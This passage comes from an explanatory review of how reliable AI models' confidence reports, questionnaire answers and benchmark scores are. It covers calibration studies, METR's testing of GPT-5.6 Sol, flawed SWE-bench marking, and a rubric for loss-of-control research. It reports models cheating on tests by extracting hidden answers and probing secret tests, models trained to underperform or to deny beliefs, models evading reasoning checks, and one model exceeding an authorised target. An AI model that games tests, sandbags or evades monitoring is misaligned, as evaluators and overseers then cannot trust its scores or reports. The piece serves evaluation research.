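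GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but its discrimination had not improved. Caution raises profits for any model with some discrimination, because the contracts it turns down first are more likely to be failures. After eight contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

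The models' decisions fitted their stated probabilities, in that each model mostly accepted contracts above some probability threshold and declined those below it. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. It does count against a contradiction between the models' stated confidence and their behaviour, since they acted on their overestimates and lost money. However, the prompt required the probability and the decision in the same reply, with the probability first, so a model may accept a contract because it has just written "LIKELIHOOD OF SUCCESS: 85%". Asking for the decision alone, in a separate conversation, would be a stronger test.

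The third experiment used 499 tasks in which a model had to repair a reported fault in existing software, using up to 70 commands per task. After every command, Barkan and colleagues asked the model for the probability that it would eventually succeed. They expected the predictions to improve as the models became familiar with a task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Only four models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

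No programmers did these tasks, so the experiments don't show whether people would have predicted their own results any better. Zell and Krizan's average correlation of 0.29 doesn't show this either, because it compares different people rather than one person's results on different tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia questions and drawings in which models discriminated about as well as people, or better.

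### Newer models

Two tests from 2026 suggest that overconfidence has persisted. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software repairs and asked for predictions before work started and again when a repair was ready for review.

| Model | Average prediction at review | Repairs that worked | AUROC before the work | AUROC at review |
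|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished repair didn't improve discrimination and may have made it slightly worse, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model predicted a 45% chance of success before starting work and gave a sensible explanation of what was likely to go wrong. At review, it raised the prediction to 82% because the code looked sound, but the repair failed.

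A fresh copy of the model made each prediction, and at review it judged a repair that another copy had written, so these are not quite self-reports. This matters less for a model than for a person, because the copy has the same abilities.

Overconfidence was also not quite universal. Three quarters of the way through a task, Claude Opus 4.5's average predicted chance of success had dropped to 17%, below its success rate of 27%. But its predictions dropped about as much on tasks it completed successfully as on tasks it failed, so the lower predictions were no more informative than the higher ones.

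*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports predictions that the large model GLM-5.2 and two small models made about their own success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. All three were overconfident on both benchmarks. The predictions in this table are approximate because they come from adding the reported overestimates to the success rates.

| Model | Easier benchmark: predicted | Easier benchmark: solved | Harder benchmark: predicted | Harder benchmark: solved |
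|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, and Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at anticipating their own success. On the easier benchmark, though, the average predictions differ by only 9 points while the success rates differ by 31, so the large model's predictions are more accurate largely because it solves more tasks. The small models' Brier scores there were 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the 0.25 or lower they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

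On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 solved it 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, which makes the prediction a fair one. But when it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes.

### Answers that change when the ability does not

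If a change of wording alters a model's stated confidence but not its performance, at least part of the stated confidence is style. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or some other character. The models stated higher confidence as the expert and lower confidence as the layman, while the share of correct answers stayed about the same. Stated confidence also varied with the character's race, gender and age, and was lower for women than for other genders. The models may only have been playing the part they were given, so the experiment shows that style can affect stated confidence, but not that the confidence in an ordinary answer is only style.

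Xu and colleagues also reduced overconfidence by asking a model how many of ten questions it could answer, without having it answer them in the same prompt. On expert-level chemistry, this cut the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from 48.5 points to 16.1, with little change in accuracy. On some easy subjects, where the gap was already small, the method widened it.

Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 12 points on repairs that failed and 11 points on repairs that worked, so they were lower overall, with no sign that the model had become better at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 and 8 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 18 and 5, so looking for bugs may have helped these models distinguish them, although the differences could be due to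 chance.

A model's general tendency to be over- or underconfident is easy to correct with records of its past results. Using a standard statistical adjustment, Kaddour and colleagues cut GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The adjustment rescales all the predictions without changing their order, so the AUROC would still be 0.58. A company that looked only at calibration would think the model's assessment of its own abilities was almost perfect, even though its predictions barely distinguished its good repairs from its bad ones.

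### Personality questionnaires for models

Researchers also give models questionnaires designed for people, most often on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sühr and colleagues object to giving models tests that psychologists calibrated on people, and add that the traits may not exist in models. Psychologists define personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a model has no personality, but researchers can check whether its answers relate to one another as people's do. It is also unclear whether the respondent is the model, each character that a prompt tells it to play, or the whole range of answers it might give. They recommend developing new constructs for models, because traits such as anxiety may be meaningless for models, which may also have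 important traits that don't apply to people.

Models also tend to give flattering answers. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied the number of questions in Big Five surveys and found a bias towards socially desirable answers in a wide range of models. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), describes this bias as too much extraversion and too little neuroticism. It also cites research in which models avoided endorsing values such as hedonism when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts. The models may have learned one way of answering surveys and another way of responding to everyday situations, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

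Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models' answers can shift. They gave nine models 50 invented characters with known personality scores and told the models to answer as each character, either honestly or to make the best possible impression. When models rated one statement at a time, the instruction to impress made the scores much more flattering. The shift was much smaller when models had to choose between equally desirable statements, and the scores still largely matched the characters. The study does not show how much models distort their answers unprompted, and experiments on faking by people have the same limitation.

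The most direct test of a model's self-reported traits is whether they predict its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had almost no effect on whether it gave way to a user's opinion. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the questionnaire scores more stable, and so more reliable, but they still predicted behaviour poorly.

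This evidence is weaker than it seems because Han and colleagues tested for the links within each model, across repeated runs with different prompts and settings. A model that always described itself as cautious and always played cautiously would show no link, because neither its score nor its play would vary. Comparing many models would be a fairer test.

Some researchers find such questionnaires useful. Okada and colleagues interpret the scores only as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standard prompts, not as evidence of a human-like inner life. For a developer who wants a chatbot to keep to an assigned character, the questionnaire is an easy way to check whether it describes itself as that character would. Stated traits may also match behaviour more closely in larger models. In Han and colleagues' study, 82% of the links between traits and behaviour for the largest Qwen model went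 in the expected direction, which was clearly better than chance. The figures for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) were not. It is therefore reasonable to use the scores to compare versions of a chatbot, but predicting how a chatbot will behave requires evidence of its actual behaviour.

### Asking a model whether it holds back

A company might also ask a model directly whether it deliberately underperforms in tests. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions of this kind to five ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B falsely said yes to three, including whether its training had taught it to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B falsely said yes to six. Both denied that their training had taught them to attack humanity, so they weren't agreeing with everything.

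The other three ordinary models made no mistakes. But a model that always gave the most reassuring answer would also have made none, so their perfect scores are little evidence of self-knowledge. It would be more informative to question versions of the same models that had been trained to hold back.

Cooney and colleagues questioned five models, built on Llama-3.3-70B, that other researchers had trained to underperform. Each gave between two and seven wrong answers out of 11. All five correctly answered yes when asked whether their training had taught them to underperform strategically on certain evaluations, but the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B also answered yes, so a yes from a model of this family gives the company no evidence that the model was trained to underperform.

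False alarms are a serious problem if few models hold back. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 hold back and all 10 correctly say yes when asked, while the other 990 falsely say yes 27% of the time, which is Llama-3.3-70B's rate over the 11 questions. The company would get about 280 yes answers, and fewer than 4% of them would be true.

Small changes of wording can also reverse an answer. In another set of questions, Llama-3.3-70B answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective". The unreliability varies between models. On 160 questions about behaviours that none of the models had been trained to show, Llama-3.3-70B reported having the behaviour 31 times, while one newer Qwen model did so once and another did so four times.

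### What it would take to show a lie

Cooney and colleagues count a false answer as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. In their example, a developer trains a model to claim that the sky is green. The model may now treat the sky as green in everything it writes, or it may just have learned to give that answer to that question. In either case, it isn't lying. Researchers who trained some of the underperforming models said that those models probably did not represent themselves as holding back, so a false "no" from them may not be a lie either.

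To show that a statement is a lie, researchers need separate evidence of what the speaker believes. Cooney and colleagues trained models to treat the user as either a woman or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of these models to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "allée". When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. In both cases, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female. On new questions where gender was relevant, the better of the two base models acted on the trained belief 78% of the time. The contradiction is very clear because the researchers trained the models to have it.

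Cooney and colleagues point out that the method is partly circular, because finding a belief that a model denies is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore confirm a lie only if some of the model's outputs reveal the belief. A model that concealed a belief in all its outputs would look the same as a model that didn't hold that belief.

Looking inside the model has not solved this so far. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Guessing would score 50%. The detectors' median accuracy was 81% to 85% when prompts led models to lie, but only 50% to 65% on models trained to lie. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

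A claim of ability is easier to check, because the company can give the model the task and see whether the program works. This test is less useful when a model claims that it *cannot* do something. If the model then fails, the claim may have been true, or it may have been false, and whatever led the model to make it may also have caused the failure.

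## Test scores as evidence of what an AI model can do

A manager can test a language model instead of relying on its description of itself. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 programming exercises, and she concludes that it can write short programs. Her conclusion depends on the exercises resembling the job, as it would with human applicants, and also on four premises about how the model got its score.

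| Premise | Example of a failure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| *Effort:* the model tried to solve the exercises. | It writes the outline of a program and stops. | Too low |
| *Fair play:* it solved them in the intended way. | It finds a file of answers and copies them. | Too high |
| *Marking:* the marks correctly record which programs work. | The marking software rejects a working program because of a function's name. | Too low or too high |
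| *Same system:* the claim is about the system that took the test. | The model can look things up in the test but not in the job. | Too low or too high |

Two failures can also cancel out. If the model copied ten answers and the marking software rejected ten working programs, the score would still be 70.

### A model that cheated

The fair-play premise failed badly when the non-profit research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, before its release. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time that skilled people typically need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people eight hours in much less time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that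 the time people take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, which makes the measure informative.

To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of many lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. A simple version of the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ˢ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. If h is eight hours and s is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

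According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would mark its work. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested using the same software.

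The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon (95% confidence interval) | Assumption about those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Without cheating, the model would have failed. |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Without cheating, it would have succeeded as often as in other runs on similar tasks. |
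| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Without cheating, it would have succeeded every time. |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length, with four fair successes, two fair failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 4 out of 10 (40%) if the manager counts the cheats as failures, 4 out of 6 (67%) if she drops them, and 8 out of 10 (80%) if she counts them as successes. She wants to know how many of the four cheating runs would have succeeded without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes that none would have, and counting them as successes assumes that all four would have. Dropping them assumes that they would have succeeded at the same two-thirds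 rate as the fair attempts, which is about 2.7 of the four.

If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the right answer is close to 40%. If it takes any shortcut it finds, even on tasks it could easily solve, the answer is higher. The manager can't tell which is true from the ten results, but could close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

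Small differences in success rate can produce very large differences in the time horizon. Suppose the ten attempts were all at eight-hour tasks and s is 1. Success rates of 40%, 67% and 80% would imply horizons of 5.3, 16 and 32 hours, so doubling the success rate multiplies the horizon by six. On a flatter curve, with s at 0.5, the horizons would be 3.6, 32 and 128 hours. The model's success rate therefore differs less between treatments than METR's estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours suggest. The 270-hour estimate, nearly seven working weeks, is also extrapolated far beyond the tasks tested, which take at most about a day.

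Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide the most evidence about a long horizon. This is why the interval is so wide.

How to score cheating depends on what the score is meant to show. A manager who wants working programs should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes by exploiting the tests is no use to her, even if the model could have written a proper one. Someone who wants to know whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous should be more careful with the 11.3-hour figure, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on fairly, and finding the exploits also took skill.

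All three treatments also assume that METR found all the cheating. In the example with ten attempts, suppose that one of the four successes counted as fair was a cheat that nobody noticed. The correct figures would then be 30%, 60% and 80%.

### What else METR relied on

Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

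This judgement is reasonable, but it relies on its own assumptions. If the model also cheated on the other benchmarks, those scores were too high, so it is even less likely that the model was far ahead. But if the other tests used unsuitable software, the scores could have been too low. The trend is based on earlier models, so it would have looked just as reassuring even if the new model was about to break it.

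OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's report. METR says both organisations understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Even a precise time horizon would describe only the kind of task that METR uses. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences from ordinary work that METR itself had pointed out: software can mark all of the tasks automatically, none requires working with anyone else, and few penalise mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a model that fails well-defined tasks is unlikely to manage messier ones, but success on METR's tasks is certainly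 weaker evidence than it looks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### When the marking is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to measure progress. For each problem, a model receives some open-source software and a description of a fault that it has to repair. Hidden tests then check whether the repair works and whether the rest of the software still works.

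OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required details missing from the description. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

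These flaws limit the score that even a perfect programmer could expect. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable from the description, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Part of the reason the best models had improved only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months may be that few fair problems remained to be solved, though the small gain could easily have looked like a slowdown in AI progress.

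The 59.4% cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. That choice also made the audit better at finding tests that reject good programs than tests that accept bad ones. Models will usually pass a test that accepts almost anything, so the problem it belongs to will not be in the sample.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter missing from the problem description, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so all three had evidently seen some of the material in training.

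If nobody can solve a problem from its description, a model that passes has either guessed well or seen the answer. The problem works like an invented tool on a checklist for job applicants, where anyone who ticks it claims experience they can't have. The faulty marking therefore helped to show that the fair-play premise had failed, although the models had done nothing during the test that anyone would call cheating.

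OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

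This time the audit also found tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers selected this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% on the whole benchmark means it passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the AI-assisted count. Some of those repairs may have been good, but the score isn't enough to tell how many.

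*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is consistent with OpenAI's 30%, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

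### The software around the model

A language model needs software called a *harness* to take most tests. The harness gives the model tasks, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can access. The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses, and it is then unclear which score to treat as the model's.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how efficiently they do it compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the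 next and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness matters more than the effort setting. Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. A researcher who used only the Standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort greatly affects performance in these games, while one who used only the Provider Adapter harness would conclude that it hardly matters.

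OpenAI had complained about the harness two months before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it uses these settings in its own products, so the higher figure is relevant to anyone who wants to know how those products would perform.

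ARC Prize now publishes both figures because they are useful for different purposes. A company choosing between models from different developers can use the Standard results, since every model has the same interface. A company that already intends to use Astra with OpenAI's settings will find the Provider Adapter result more relevant. It is less clear which result to use when comparing the model with people. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, which favours the Provider Adapter. But ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should also be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

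Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in a few months.

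The starting conditions of a test can cause the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network to test whether models could take it over. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says it "broke in on the first try". But Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can take over such a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that it could get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting positions separately.

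### Reading a low score

A fair, correctly marked success is strong evidence that a model can do a task. A failure can have causes other than inability. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at puzzle games partly because the harness discarded its reasoning, and many programs marked as failures on SWE-bench Verified probably worked. Researchers have also shown that models can score below their ability when they have a reason to. A low score is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of a model's ability. The AI Security Institute interprets its own results this way and, according to Engadget, considers even the Astra models' perfect record to show only their minimum capabilities.

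A failed test should reassure an evaluator less if a capable model would also be likely to fail it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do some dangerous task. An incapable model always fails her test, and a capable one fails 5% of the time through bad luck. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable drops to about 5%. But if there is also a 20% chance that poor effort or an unsuitable harness would keep a capable model from showing its ability in this test, the chance that it is capable drops only to about 19%.

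Repeating the test does little to show whether the model is capable. If it fails ten times in a row, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but the chance that it is capable is still about 17%, because whatever kept a capable model from showing its ability the first time may do so every time.

To learn more, the evaluator needs separate evidence of effort, such as the reasoning that a model writes while it works. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and detected many cases of cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the unedited reasoning. This evidence is useful only if the reasoning reflects what determines the model's answers. METR therefore thinks it important that OpenAI refrains from training its models on how their reasoning looks, because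 such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A developer knows things about a model's training that outside testers cannot see. But the value of its answers depends on whether it reports honestly and knows if its model is underperforming. The model's self-reports add little, because ordinary models often wrongly report that they underperform.

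An evaluator can also rule out more innocent causes of a low score. She can try several prompts and harnesses, and test a version of the model without its usual guardrails, as the AI Security Institute did, so that she doesn't mistake a refusal for an inability. She can also compare the result with the model's performance in ordinary use. If the model does something for customers every day that it fails to do in the test, the test is not measuring what it can do. OpenAI already uses a similar method to look for misconduct. According to Transformer, the company takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead.

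Such comparisons matter more if models can recognise a test. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have noticed less often, or it may have noticed without saying so. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading checks on its reasoning in some tests. Clean reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that this model was trying than it was for GPT-5.

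METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported other incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. This is only partly convincing, since a monitor that catches clumsy cheating may still miss careful cheating. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has since reported that, in its own test of whether models go beyond an authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, ruling out the second explanation takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a normal evaluation before release does not provide.

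### A rubric for studies of dangerous abilities

Researchers who study whether people could lose control of AI systems face all these problems at once. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a rubric for judging such studies. It defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The paper applies the rubric to 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this, including strategic deception and the ability to act autonomously.

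The rubric has three parts, which it adapts from the framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. *Construct validity* concerns whether a study measures the property it claims to measure. *Content validity* concerns whether it covers all the important aspects of that property. *External validity* concerns whether the results would hold in real use, including whether a model's awareness of the test could have affected them. Each part receives a rating of "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". For construct validity, the ratings depend partly on these two requirements:

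| Rating | Definition of the construct | Alternative explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Explicit and precise, with clear boundaries | Tested and ruled out, or otherwise addressed |
| Proceed with caution | Stated, but imprecise about borderline cases | Some untested ones remain plausible |
| Insufficient | Vague or inconsistent | Obvious ones not addressed |

Alternative explanations for a result include memorisation and following instructions. A model that deceives someone after being prompted to pursue its goal at all costs may only be doing as it was told. Bean and colleagues counted how many benchmark papers define their construct, and this rubric goes further by covering what else could have produced the result.

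If a study is rated "insufficient" on any part, Uuk and colleagues call its evidence speculative. If most of its ratings are "caution", they call the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the results count for or against it. A study needs at least two "reasonable" ratings and no "insufficient" ones to support a stronger judgement. These labels describe the quality of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely.

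Six of the eight properties were judged weakly plausible, autonomous replication speculative, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) weakly implausible. Only one study met the standard for a stronger judgement, and it was evidence against situational awareness. METR's original paper on time horizons was rated "caution" on all three parts as evidence that models can act autonomously. Two studies of deliberate underperformance each received one "insufficient" rating. They still show that the behaviour can occur, but are little evidence of how often models would do it in practice.

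The rubric is also a measuring instrument, and its reliability is uncertain. Three of the authors rated each study separately, and all three agreed on 60% of the 75 ratings. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24 out of a possible 1. This figure understates their agreement, because 79% of the individual ratings were "caution" and the standard correction produces low values when raters mostly use one category. A statistic designed for such cases gave 0.67. But if nearly all ratings are the same, the rubric does little to distinguish good studies from mediocre ones.

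The raters were not completely independent either. Uuk and colleagues had AI models list possible weaknesses in each study, and they did not strictly keep these lists from the raters. The three raters may therefore have missed the same weaknesses that the AI models missed.

They also tested how much the results depend on how strict the ratings are. Six of the eight properties would be rated speculative under stricter ratings, while more generous ones would move situational awareness from weakly implausible to weakly plausible. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025, so the rating for situational awareness in particular may not apply to models like GPT-6.2 Astra.

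None of the studies received a rating of "reasonable" for external validity. More realistic tests would improve external validity for some properties, but a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape its developer's control could cause the harm researchers want to prevent. Uuk and colleagues therefore think that responsible research may never produce evidence with high external validity for the most dangerous properties.

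## How the assumptions of automated hiring tools are found and tested

A hiring tool is easier to test from outside than a dangerous ability in an AI model, because anyone who buys a subscription can upload a résumé and see its score. But outsiders can rarely find out what data a vendor used to build its tool, or how well the people it recommended performed on the job. An auditor therefore has to work out what the vendor and the employer are assuming, and choose assumptions she can check using only résumés and scores.

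### A matrix for finding assumptions

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, propose a matrix with seven entries for describing a hiring tool. The entries are the tool's name, the stage of hiring at which employers use it, its goal, its data, its function (how it turns the data into a result), the assumption that makes it seem useful, and the intellectual origin of that assumption. An auditor can take some of this from advertisements. To identify the assumption, she should also interview the developers and the hiring managers who use the tool. She may need to do historical research to trace the assumption's origin.

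Sloane and colleagues used public information to fill in the matrix for several products, including Codility, which sets coding tests, and Humantic AI, which predicts people's personalities from what they write about themselves.

| Entry | Codility | Humantic AI | Do existing audits cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring stage | Screening | Screening | Generally not |
| Goal | Assess skill | Assess personality | Sometimes |
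| Data | Coding exercises | Résumé, LinkedIn profile, Twitter profile | Sometimes |
| Function | Screens candidates in or out by test performance | Matches candidates to jobs by personality profile | Sometimes |
| Assumption | Performance on the test predicts job skills | Personality is a good predictor of job fit | Generally not |
| Intellectual origin | Aptitude testing: the idea that test scores predict ability | Personality types: the idea that personality is stable and predicts performance | Generally not |

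An ordinary bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a coding test passes 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the auditor finds no bias. But drawing names from a hat would, on average, give the same result, so equal pass rates are no evidence that the people who passed can program.

The hiring stage matters because employers often use several tools in a row. Suppose one tool finds candidates online and invites 800 men and 200 women to apply, and a tenth of each group do so. A second tool then shortlists a quarter of the applicants from each group, 20 men and 5 women. An auditor who examines only the second tool will find that it selects men and women at the same rate, but four out of five people on the shortlist are men because the first tool invited four times as many men as women.

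Some tools fail because their underlying assumption is false. Sloane and colleagues give the example of software that judges from a video interview whether a candidate is trustworthy. If facial expressions do not reveal trustworthiness, the vendor could remove every difference between groups and the software still could not tell who is trustworthy.

A single line is often too short to state a tool's assumptions fully. "Personality is a good predictor of job fit" leaves out the more doubtful premise that software can infer someone's personality from a résumé. The entry for origins also depends on who fills it in. *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2021), which first presented the matrix, traced Humantic AI to physiognomy, the idea that a person's appearance reveals their character. A year later, the same authors traced it to personality types, which seems to fit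 a tool that analyses text better. An idea with a disreputable history can still be correct, so this entry is mainly useful for helping an auditor find relevant criticisms.

### Holding two vendors to their own premises

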